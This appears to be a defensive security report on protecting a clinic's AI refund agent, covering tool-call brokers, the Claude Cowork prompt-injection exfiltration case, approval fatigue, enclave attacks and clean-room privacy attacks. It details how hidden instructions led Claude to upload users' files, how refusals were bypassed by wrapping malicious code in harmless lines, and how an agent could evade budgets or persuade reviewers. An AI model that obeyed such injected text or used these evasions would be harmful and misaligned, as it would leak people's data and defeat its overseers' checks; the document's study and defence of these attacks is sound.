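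CapSeal refuses badly formed requests by checking them against a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields, but checking against a schema does not establish whether a payment number is the right one. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes which tools an agent may use from whether it may make a particular call with particular values. He examined the public code of three popular agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose the agent's tools, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. The Stripe toolkit passes along the amount, customer and payment that the model supplies. The audit did not cover any checks that Stripe makes on its own servers.

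Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks whether the tool and any restricted values, such as account numbers, are on the operator's lists, whether the amount is within the limit, and whether the call carries an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeat of the same request. It refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. The operator writes the lists, and nothing in them may come from a model's output, because an injection that corrupts the request could then also corrupt the rules.

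An early version of ScopeGate refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but it accepted NaN ("not a number"), a special value in computer arithmetic for which every such comparison is false. The corrected version accepts only an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling.

The corrected version refused all 48 prepared attacks. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that learned the reason for each refusal and tried again. Mellafe Zuvic notes that these results cover only the attacks he tried. ScopeGate checks each call separately and keeps no running total, so a series of $200 refunds to approved accounts would pass if each had a valid idempotency key.

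Narrow permissions matter even more when one agent delegates work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated an organisation with 8,100 possible actions and let an attacker control a sub-agent, which carries out part of another agent's task. When the main agent passed on its own broad token, the sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions. When a broker issued a narrower token for each task, it could take an average of 1.5. This difference follows from the set-up, because the narrower token listed only the actions in the task. The main difficulty is describing a real task that precisely. The simulation does show that the harm from a broad token grows with the size of the organisation, while the harm from a narrow one does not. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

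### When a permitted service issues new credentials

Some services can give the agent a new credential in response to a valid request. For example, Stripe can create ephemeral keys, which are short-lived and give an app access to one customer's data. Stripe also lets some apps create ordinary API keys with the `api_key_write` permission, which it grants only after reviewing the app.

If the agent created a new key, it would hold that key itself and could use it without the broker's caps or counts. A filter that searches replies for the clinic's payment key would miss the new key, because it is a different string. The refund job doesn't need to create keys, tokens or login links, so the clinic should block every path that creates them, both in the broker's rules and in the payment key's scopes.

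Stripe also lets customers restrict a key to certain network addresses. If the clinic's payment key works only from the broker's address, a copy won't work from anywhere else, and Stripe notifies the clinic if someone tries to use one there. The clinic sets these restrictions separately for each key, so it should not assume they cover a key the agent has just created.

### How data left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

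An attacker can also use a permitted service to take data out. Anthropic learned this from a weakness that outsiders reported twice. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the weakness, which was in the feature that lets Claude run code in a chat. By default, that code could reach only a short list of domains, mostly for downloading software. The list included api.anthropic.com, which programs use to access Anthropic's services, including storage for files of up to 30 megabytes. The researcher hid instructions in a document and included an API key for his own Anthropic account. Claude saved the user's latest conversation to a file and used that key to upload it to the researcher's account.

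Claude often refused because a visible API key in the instructions looked suspicious. Disguising the key did not reliably prevent refusals, but surrounding the malicious code with harmless lines, such as one that prints "Hello, world", worked. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope for its security programme, then reversed that decision five days later. The researcher suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

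The same route was open when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack on a folder of confidential property documents:

1. The user gives Cowork access to the folder.
2. The user adds a Word file that appears to be a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude. It contains further instructions in white, one-point type that the user cannot see.
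3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the documents with the skill, and Claude reads the hidden text.
4. Following that text, Claude runs a command that uploads the largest available file to api.anthropic.com with the attacker's API key.
5. The attacker opens the file in their own account. In the demonstration it held financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

Cowork did not ask the user to approve any step. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration, but a similar attack worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5.

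Hiding the user's credentials did not help, because Claude used a credential that the attacker had supplied. The network filter worked as designed and let the upload through because api.anthropic.com was on its list of allowed destinations. Cowork cannot function without that address, so Anthropic could not remove it from the list.

Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated computer in which the agent's code runs. The proxy intercepts requests to Anthropic and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Because the check runs there, it may fail if the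 agent's code gains full control of the virtual machine.

Anthropic used to treat the list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that domain. Approving api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could reach the model had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

The clinic faces the same problem with Stripe, which lets account holders upload files and create links to them. Anyone can open a Stripe account, so an attacker could put their own Stripe key in an email and tell the agent to upload patient records with it. A broker that only replaces placeholders might forward that request unchanged, because it contains no placeholder and goes to an approved host. The broker can prevent this by removing any key the agent supplies, as CapSeal does. The clinic should also block the upload paths, since the agent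 could otherwise store records in the clinic's own account and create a link for an outsider.

### When the reply contains a secret

Filters that search replies for the key are imperfect. Services that expect the key in the web address create an extra risk, because a reply may repeat the address, for instance in a link to the next page of results. Kenney and colleagues encountered one such service, the economic data service FRED, by accident. Their vault was set to send the key in a header instead, so the call failed without exposing anything.

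Kenney and colleagues also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. The vault attaches a credential only to requests for its approved host, so the websites never received one. They did not test an approved service that returns the credential, or redirects, in which a service tells the caller to resend the request to another address.

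A reply may also contain a secret that the broker has never held, such as one returned by Stripe's function for looking up secrets stored by apps. Searching the reply for the payment key would not catch such a secret. For refunds, the broker can avoid the problem by building its own reply from only the refund's number, status and amount. The agent would then not receive a stray key, but it could still infer something private by combining many permitted answers.

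### Human approval

The limits so far cannot detect a refund that satisfies every rule but rests on a patient's lie, which a person can catch by checking the booking record. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how the company holds sensitive actions for review. By default, every refund requested with an agent-tagged key needs approval. Stripe returns an error to the agent and sends the request to a reviewer, then completes the refund if the reviewer approves it. Requests expire after 14 days. The clinic can limit reviews to refunds above a certain amount, or to times when the agent makes too many requests, and it can choose to block refunds in those cases instead of reviewing them.

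The requester can attach a reason, which gives a hijacked agent a chance to persuade the reviewer. Hartman's draft forbids its broker from considering the reason, but a human reviewer will probably read it. The reviewer should compare the refund with the clinic's own records, whatever reason the requester gives.

People also pay less attention to each approval prompt as the number grows, according to Anthropic, which found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate does not measure how many approvals were mistakes. Anthropic reduced the number of prompts by 84% by running commands in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, so that fewer commands needed permission.

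Anthropic later added an automatic mode, in which a model decides which commands need a person's approval. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. The company therefore treats it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. Anthropic did not rely on approval prompts for Cowork because office workers cannot be expected to judge a line of shell code. A refund is easier to judge, but a receptionist who had to review all 30 of a clinic's refunds each day would soon click "approve" out of habit. It would be better for the broker to handle small refunds for appointments on the cancellation list and send the receptionist only the few that are large or for appointments not on the list.

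## Running the secret-handling code in a secure enclave

If the clinic runs its broker in a secure enclave, it can place less trust in the people and software that control the broker's machine. This matters most when the clinic rents the machine from a cloud company.

Most server enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical machine with others. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Intel's older SGX protects a single program or part of one. Both kinds of enclave are also called trusted execution environments (TEEs).

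### Encrypted memory and measured code

A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's chips prevent this. A small security processor on the same chip as the main one creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine. The chip encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, and the hypervisor never has the key.

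Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from swapping one encrypted page of memory for another, or putting back an old copy. The chip therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and checks that table when software uses memory. The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down, so the cloud company could halt the clinic's refunds.

For attestation, the security processor measures the virtual machine as it loads. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the data changes, and updates it with each page:

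*D*ᵢ = SHA-384(*D*ᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(*page*ᵢ), *address*ᵢ, *type*ᵢ, *permissions*ᵢ)

Here *D*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of everything loaded so far, and the last value is the measurement. Loading the same pages in a different order changes the measurement. It usually covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the startup files, but not programs that load later from a disk or the network. The clinic therefore has to include the broker in the startup files, or have those files check the broker before running it.

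### Releasing the payment key

The clinic keeps the payment key on a server of its own until the enclave has passed its checks. With AMD's hardware, the release could go as follows:

1. The clinic builds a virtual machine image containing the broker and calculates its expected measurement. The build must give exactly the same bytes every time, because even a stray timestamp changes the measurement.
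2. The cloud company starts the image, and the security processor measures it.
3. The broker creates a key pair for an encrypted connection and keeps the private key in protected memory.
4. The clinic's server sends a random number. The broker hashes this number together with its public key and asks the security processor for a report that includes the hash.
5. The security processor signs the report. Its signing key depends on secrets built into the chip and on the firmware version.
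6. The clinic's server checks that the signature traces back to AMD's root certificate, of which it already has a copy, and that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate. It then checks the measurement, the firmware version, the hash and that debugging is off.
7. If everything matches, the server sends the payment key over the connection that the broker's private key secures.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The public key ties the report to this connection. Checking the signature alone would not be enough, because anyone can run their own code in a genuine AMD enclave and get a validly signed report about it.

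The agent plays no part in this exchange and never receives the key. Each update to the broker changes the measurement, so the clinic must approve the new measurement before the updated broker can get the key.

Tying the report to the connection is difficult. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who receives a client's data and relays the requests to the real service, so everything appears to work. The paper's remedy, TLSLatch, checks that the server's temporary key for each connection came from the enclave, and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds.

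SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes related research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, that tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None prevented attacks in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. Because the protocol verifies a server's software but not its location, an attacker who has broken into one enclave machine could divert the clinic's connection to that machine.

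### Broker, tools or model

The clinic could put only the broker in an enclave, or also the agent's tools, or the model as well.

| Inside the enclave | Hidden from the machine's operator | What the model can read |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | The payment key | Its whole context, which does not include the key |
| Broker and tools | The key, and patient records while the tools process them | Its whole context, including the tools' results |
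| Broker, tools and model | The key, the records, the prompts and the model's reasoning | Its whole context, including the tools' results |

Jin and colleagues propose a version of CapSeal that runs the key handling, policy checks and session control inside an enclave, which would protect the keys even from an agent with administrator rights on the machine. CapSeal relies on the operating system to identify which program is calling, and this would need to change because an enclave cannot trust the operating system outside it. A signed identity token for each agent could identify the caller instead.

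Moving the tools into the enclave keeps patient records from the hosting company while a query runs, but the results still go to the model, where its operator can read them. The move also creates a danger if the agent writes its own scripts. Those scripts load after the measurement, and one with administrator rights in the same virtual machine as the broker could read the payment key, because memory encryption does not separate programs inside one enclave. The tools should therefore run in a separate enclave. SEV-SNP's four privilege levels within a virtual machine could also keep the tools from reading the broker's memory.

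If the model also runs inside the enclave, the operator can no longer read the prompts or the patient data in them. The model still can, because the chip decrypts the data before the model processes it. A prompt injection in a patient's email therefore works just as well inside an enclave, and a self-directed model can still use anything in its context, such as a payment key that the enclave hides from the cloud company.

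Consumer AI services use this arrangement to keep users' data from the company that runs the servers. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and Apple publishes the software images for outside researchers to inspect. The servers do not keep requests after answering them. Meta's Private Processing also handles AI requests from WhatsApp in enclaves. SC Media lists it among the systems affected by the diversion attacks.

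### The interposer attacks

Four attacks in 2025 and 2026 broke server enclaves with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the chips' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text while the key is unchanged. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it.

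Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used such repeats to steal a key that vouches for Intel's attestations. Each signature involves a secret number *k*. The signing code first fills a table with precomputed values, then uses successive pieces of *k* to choose entries from it. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the table filled and matched it to the later lookups, which revealed *k* a few bits at a time. In the signature scheme ECDSA, a signature (*r*, *s*) on a message with hash *z* satisfies

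*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *r* × *d*) mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* can therefore solve for *d*, and the researchers needed only one signature. With the stolen key, they could forge reports for software running outside any enclave, on any processor. They also ran a web interface for a language model with no protection at all while it passed NVIDIA's attestation check, using a report from a different computer.

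Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this feature from the server version to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

WireTap used the same method on older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap's interposer can be built from second-hand electronics. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, instead makes several addresses refer to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an unprotected address.

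The 2026 attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues), discards data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were current. The old value still decrypts correctly, and the chip cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers discarded the blank entries that should have filled a new memory map, leaving in place entries they had prepared. This gave their own virtual machine access to any address in memory.

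They then tried to switch another virtual machine into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and once it worked they could copy that machine's memory in plain text and restore the original settings. They also replaced the measurement of a rogue virtual machine with that of a trusted one, so the rogue one passed attestation. TDX has a stronger optional mode that prevents the memory theft but not the forged measurement.

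| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical access, for under 45 minutes | A key for forging attestations |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Physical access to the motherboard and control of the host | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
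| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access, for about 15 minutes, and a modified operating system | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD enclave |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | A few minutes to install the board, and control of the host | On TDX, another machine's memory and forged attestations |

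The two attack times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, whose planned blockchain relies on enclaves. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack to tamper with DDR5 memory, whereas TEE.fail had only observed memory traffic. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

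### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD say they don't promise protection against these attacks. Intel says its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when an attacker has physical access, so it did not plan to issue official vulnerability numbers for WireTap and Battering RAM. It recommends a stronger integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel takes the same position on *TEE.fail* (2025), which attacks newer memory.

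AMD takes a similar position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and plans no fixes for either attack. However, it previously announced firmware updates against a different physical attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considers that attack out of scope too.

These replies are consistent with the companies' published threat models, but they leave customers relying on an awkward assumption. The cloud company usually both runs the hypervisor and guards the building, and Asad and colleagues point out that it is untrusted in the first role and trusted in the second under AMD's design. The Ritual employee argues that this can still be reasonable, because a stranger cannot easily get past the guards and ID checks at a large data centre. A technician with access to the servers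 is a greater danger. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government.

The clinic also needs to know that its enclave is in such a building. According to the essay, Google's cloud provides no signed statement that a given TDX or SEV-SNP machine is in its data centres. The author can run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google. Microsoft's cloud does provide a certificate that the machine is in its cloud, though the hardware report measures Microsoft's software layer and not the customer's operating system. Intel has proposed a standard way for operators to sign for the machines they control, but the essay says the tools for it are not yet available. In the meantime, the clinic could release its key only to specific processors it knows are in a guarded building, which is one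 of the remedies Chuang and colleagues suggest.

### Which attacks a software agent could use

The refund agent couldn't use any of the interposer attacks, because it is confined to a sandbox and can only send requests to the broker. The attacks require someone to open the server and insert the board. After that, DDRop runs entirely in software, so an agent that controlled the host could use a board someone else had installed.

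Using a stolen attestation key requires no hardware either. Once someone extracts the key in a laboratory and publishes it, software anywhere can sign false reports with it. An agent that obtained such a key could run a program outside any enclave, sign a false report for it, and ask the clinic's server for the payment key. The server would refuse if it accepted reports only from listed processors and the stolen key came from a processor that wasn't on the list.

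Other attacks work remotely but require control of the host. An agent that manages a company's servers might have that control from the start, while the clinic's agent would first have to break out of its sandbox and take over the broker's host.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes one such attack. The host interferes with the part of the processor that tracks a program's place in memory, and can make the protected virtual machine run the attacker's code. The researchers recovered a private key from a single faulty signature. The attacker has to share a processor core with the virtual machine through hyperthreading, which lets one core run two tasks at once. AMD has issued updates. Its attestation reports also record whether hyperthreading is on, so the clinic can refuse to send its key to a machine where it is.

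Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that modifies the startup firmware, which the cloud company controls. The modified firmware leaves part of the chip's memory routing unlocked and discards the security processor's attempt to set up its table of page owners, but the chip still reports success. The attack worked every time, giving the researchers access to protected memory and letting them forge reports. AMD has released firmware updates. An agent would need to change the firmware and restart the server, which an administrator can do remotely.

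Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. AMD derives each firmware version's signing key from this secret through a chain of hashes. A key from old firmware can't be used to calculate a newer one, but anyone with the root secret can calculate every key and forge a report for any version. The attack starts by loading old firmware with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, and the code that permits this is permanently fixed in the chip. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the extraction depends on the earlier flaw. Requiring recent firmware does not protect the clinic from forged Milan reports, but the clinic can reject all Milan processors, since each processor family has its own certificates.

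An attacker who controls the host may also learn something without breaking the encryption. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research that traced which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine used. Such patterns can reveal secrets when the secrets affect which parts of memory a program uses. AMD considers such techniques out of scope for its own chips and advises developers to write code whose timing does not depend on secret values. The clinic can make all these attacks harder by keeping the broker on a machine that no agent administers.

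### What attestation does not show

Even a genuine report from an uncompromised chip only identifies the code that was loaded. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as an identity, with no information about how the code will behave. If the broker contains a backdoor, the chip measures it with the rest of the code, and the report still matches the value the clinic calculated from the same image.

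Attestation doesn't catch honest mistakes either. The early version of ScopeGate, which accepted "not a number" as a refund amount, would have passed attestation as easily as the corrected one. An agent can look for such mistakes by sending unusual requests through the broker's normal interface, without any access to the host. If a request makes the broker reveal its key, the enclave can't prevent it, because the broker is allowed to read that key.

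The report also describes the code only as it was at startup. If an attacker takes over the program an hour later, its measurement stays the same. A new report with a fresh random number does not reveal the change, because the number shows only when the hardware signed the report.

Someone therefore has to examine the code before the clinic approves its measurement. This is more practical for a small broker than for a virtual machine that also holds a web browser, a database connector and a model. The clinic also needs the source code and a way to reproduce the build from it. According to the Ritual employee's essay, Google signs the measurements of its enclave firmware but does not publish the source. A customer can confirm that the firmware is what Google intended to run, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does.

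## Letting an agent query private records through a data clean room

Unlike an enclave, a data clean room limits what the agent may ask about the clinic's patients. It also restricts the answers. In *Don’t leave the door to your data clean room open!*, Desfontaines gives the example of a health insurer and a company running a cancer trial. The insurer contributes its customers' demographic details and the trial company contributes diagnoses. The clean room combines them and releases only statistics about the treatment. The clinic can use the same kind of service, with its own agent asking the questions.

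### The rules a query has to pass

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires a table's owner to choose an analysis rule before anyone can query the table. Of the three main types, an aggregation rule permits counts, sums and averages. A list rule permits queries that return individual rows that several tables have in common, which the clinic wants to withhold. A custom rule permits queries the owner has reviewed, or any query from accounts the owner has approved. If a query uses several owners' tables, the strictest of their controls applies.

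The clinic could limit the agent to a single approved query that counts missed appointments by diagnosis and month. This is the safest arrangement, but someone would have to review a new query every time a manager had a new question. If the clinic lets the agent write its own queries, it has to rely on automatic limits.

The main safeguard is a minimum group size. AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds* describes a setting that removes any row of a result based on fewer than *N* people, where *N* can be from 2 to 100,000. The service blocks minimums, maximums and medians because each can be one person's exact value. By default it also blocks formulas inside a sum, since a formula can keep one small group's salaries and turn everyone else's into zero.

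Filters need their own limits because a postcode and a date of birth together would often single out a patient as well as a name does. AWS's *Comparison controls* lets the owner list the columns that a query may compare with a typed-in value, such as a postcode. Once there is a minimum group size, nobody can filter on the column that identifies patients, but queries can filter on every other column until the owner makes a list.

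A separate list controls joins, which match rows in one table with rows in another. The clinic could let the agent count the patients that the clinic and a pharmacy have in common, but not match the two tables on email addresses. The service also rejects queries for people who are missing from a protected table, because the result would reveal who is absent.

According to AWS's *Considerations and limitations*, the minimum in these rules does not apply to a plain count over one table with no grouping or join. "How many diabetics missed an appointment?" can be such a count. Even with a minimum of 100, the agent could ask how many diabetics live at 14 Mill Road and get the answer 1, unless the clinic has blocked filters on addresses.

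The service also allows queries that test whether a group's maximum exceeds a given number, because the maximum itself never appears in the output. Unless the clinic blocks comparisons on the unpaid bill column, the agent could find the largest unpaid bill in a group by halving the range of possible amounts with each query. For bills up to $65,536, finding the exact dollar amount would take 16 queries.

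Many clean rooms also log queries so that the data owners can inspect them. The log is useful after a leak, but it may not prevent one, because each query in an attack can look routine.

### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose the clinic sets a minimum group size of 100. The agent asks for the total cost of psychiatric medication for one doctor's 101 patients, and the answer is $48,310. It then asks for the same total without patients born on 4 March 1961. Only one of the doctor's patients has that birthday, so the group has 100 members and passes the check. The answer is $47,900, which reveals that the excluded patient's medication cost $410.

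This kind of subtraction, which also exposed the antidepressant user at 14 Mill Road, is called a differencing attack. AWS gives a similar example with an employee's salary and acknowledges that a minimum group size does not prevent the attack. The clean room applies the minimum to each query separately, but the leak comes from comparing the results of two queries. A larger minimum would not help, because the agent could still subtract a total for 5,000 patients from a total for 5,001.

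An agent can learn private information without choosing its queries carefully. Desfontaines describes a table that breaks down trial results by gender, with the small numbers blanked out. Anyone can recover the blanks by subtracting the visible numbers from the totals. In his example, the nonbinary participants had one positive diagnosis and no negative ones. An insurer that knew someone was a nonbinary participant would learn that person's diagnosis, even though the report had passed every check.

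### Too many accurate answers

Differencing exposes one person at a time, but Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker can reconstruct most of a database from enough aggregate answers, even when every answer is slightly wrong. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) cites this result as one reason that releasing only aggregates does not protect privacy.

The simplest version has a short proof. Each of *n* patients either takes a certain drug or does not. The attacker may ask how many people in any group take it, and every answer is within *E* of the truth. The attacker asks about every possible group, then writes down any list of drug takers whose count for each group is within *E* of the answer.

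For the group of patients whom this list wrongly marks as taking the drug, the list gives a count equal to the size of the group, while the true count is zero. Both numbers are within *E* of the answer the attacker received, so they differ by at most 2*E*, and the group has at most 2*E* members. By the same argument, at most 2*E* patients are wrongly marked as not taking the drug. The list therefore contains at most 4*E* mistakes. With 10,000 patients and answers that are off by at most 50, the list would be correct for at least 98% of patients.

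An agent can't ask about every group in practice, because *n* patients form 2ⁿ groups. Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient attack that asks on the order of *n*(log *n*)² questions about random groups. It recovers nearly every entry if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, which is 100 for 10,000 patients. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this attack, because a random group contains about half the patients. The query language may prevent it, since the agent needs some way to specify random groups.

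A clean room therefore has to limit how many answers it gives or make them less accurate. Differential privacy provides a way to work out how much noise is safe for a given number of questions, which the theorem does not.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one person's record can change the probability of any answer. Take two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's record. A randomised method *M* of answering queries is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

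Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one patient's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. Many systems use a looser version that adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

The definition also limits how well anyone can tell whether a person's record is in the data. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) gives the relation as

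true positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The true positive rate is the share of people in the data whom an attacker correctly identifies as present, and the false positive rate is the share of people not in the data whom the attacker wrongly identifies as present. The table applies this to an attacker with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, with δ = 0.

| ε | *e*^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
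|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 20 | 485 million | 100% |

According to AWS's *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput*, customers can set a total ε from 1 to 20. At 20, the guarantee is too weak to rule out anything, although the actual leak may be far smaller than the worst case it allows.

The usual way to achieve differential privacy for a number is the Laplace mechanism. Let *f*(*D*) be the true answer and Δ the most that one person's record can change it. The mechanism adds random noise *x* with probability density

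(ε / 2Δ) × *e*^(−ε|*x*|/Δ).

The density of an output *z* then depends on the distance between *z* and *f*(*D*). Changing one record moves *f*(*D*) by at most Δ, which changes the exponent by at most ε, so the density changes by a factor of at most *e*^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε.

For a count, Δ is 1. For a total, Δ depends on the largest amount one patient can contribute, so the clinic has to set a cap. If the cap on medication costs is $5,000 and ε is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about $71,000, which would hide the $410 difference and make the $48,310 total useless. Snowflake, which also sells a clean room, calls the permitted range of values a privacy domain and advises narrowing it when answers are too noisy.

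Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups, even when they reveal something about individuals. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the example of a correlation between smoking and lung cancer. The correlation would be almost the same without any one person's record, so differential privacy allows its release, and anyone can use it to estimate a known smoker's risk. Similarly, if nearly all of a clinic's patients on a certain drug have HIV, an agent can use that statistic to infer that someone known to take the drug probably has HIV.

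### Averaging away the noise

Suppose the agent tries to find out whether one patient takes an antidepressant by asking how many people with her postcode and date of birth take one. The true answer is 0 or 1. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/0.1, or about 14, so the agent learns almost nothing from one answer. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the agent guesses "yes" whenever the noisy answer is above one-half, it is right about 52% of the time.

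If the clean room adds fresh noise to each answer, the agent can ask the same question 400 times and average the answers. The standard deviation falls to 14.1/√400, or about 0.7, and the agent's guess is right about 76% of the time. After 1,600 questions, it is right about 92% of the time.

The privacy losses of separate answers add up, so 400 answers at ε = 0.1 have a total privacy loss of ε = 40. A clean room with a privacy budget of ε = 1 would stop after ten answers. The agent could not be right more than *e*/(1 + *e*), or 73%, of the time, however it combined those ten answers.

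A simple defence against repeated queries is to give the same answer to the same question. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested this with a user's agent that sends medical measurements to an outside service, which tries to work out the true values. When the agent added fresh noise for each request, the service's error fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16. When the agent added noise once and reused the result, further requests did not reduce the error.

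Even if the clean room reuses answers to identical questions, the agent can get new ones by rewording its questions. For example, it could get a second estimate of the total by adding the counts of patients under 40 and patients aged 40 or over. Anshumaan and colleagues' RootGuard addresses this by adding noise to the original values and calculating everything else from the noisy versions. Nothing calculated from a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee. The clinic could do the same by publishing a table of noisy monthly counts and letting the agent query that table instead of the records. The agent could then ask any number of questions without further loss of privacy, but only about the categories in the table.

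### What a pooled budget prevents

An agent can choose each question based on the last answer. If a count for one street is too noisy, it can try an age group, then a diagnosis, and keep the combination that isolates its target. It can do this for days. If it has several accounts, or can start other agents, it can divide the questions among them so that no single log looks suspicious.

A budget limits all of this as long as everyone who might share answers also shares a single budget. The sum of the ε values is a valid limit even when each question depends on earlier answers. But if 20 accounts each had a budget of 1, agents that pooled their answers would have a combined budget of 20. AWS tells customers to assume that the party running queries and the other data providers are working together to extract personal data.

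In AWS's *Differential privacy policy*, one budget covers all the protected tables in a collaboration, which is AWS's term for a group of parties sharing data. Each query uses some of the budget, and queries stop when it runs out. If the clinic offered the same records in two collaborations, it would have to add their budgets together. The clinic can raise the budget at any time but cannot lower it after querying starts. An agent that runs out will probably report that it needs more to finish its task, but granting the request weakens every patient's protection, including for answers already given.

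AWS can also renew the budget every month, but it warns that this can reveal any amount of information if the agent keeps querying the same rows. Monthly renewal suits data that is new each month. Most of the clinic's patients and their diagnoses stay the same from month to month, so renewal would gradually undo the protection.

Limiting the number of queries is a cruder safeguard. AWS (2025) introduced data access budgets that cap how often anyone can analyse a table per day, week or month, or over its lifetime. This slows an attack, but a harmless query counts as much as a revealing one, and the owner can reset the budget.

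The main drawback of differential privacy is lost accuracy, which is worst for small datasets. If 37 diabetics missed appointments last month, noise with a standard deviation of 14 makes the count nearly useless. The clinic could use ε = 1 for this question each month, which would lower the standard deviation to 1.4 but use up a privacy budget of 12 in a year on one statistic. AWS's service doesn't allow so little noise, since its lowest setting is meant to hide the contributions of 10 users. The service suits an advertiser with millions of customers better than a clinic. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) notes that, for data about *n* people, strong differential privacy can keep the error in *d* averages to around √*d*/*n*, so the same protection reduces accuracy less as the dataset grows.

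AWS customers also have to choose between protections, because AWS's minimum group sizes and comparison limits can't be used with differential privacy. AWS blocks queries that join two providers' tables when both use differential privacy. The clinic's reviewed query would be safer than either option for routine questions, and differential privacy would be better for questions nobody can foresee.

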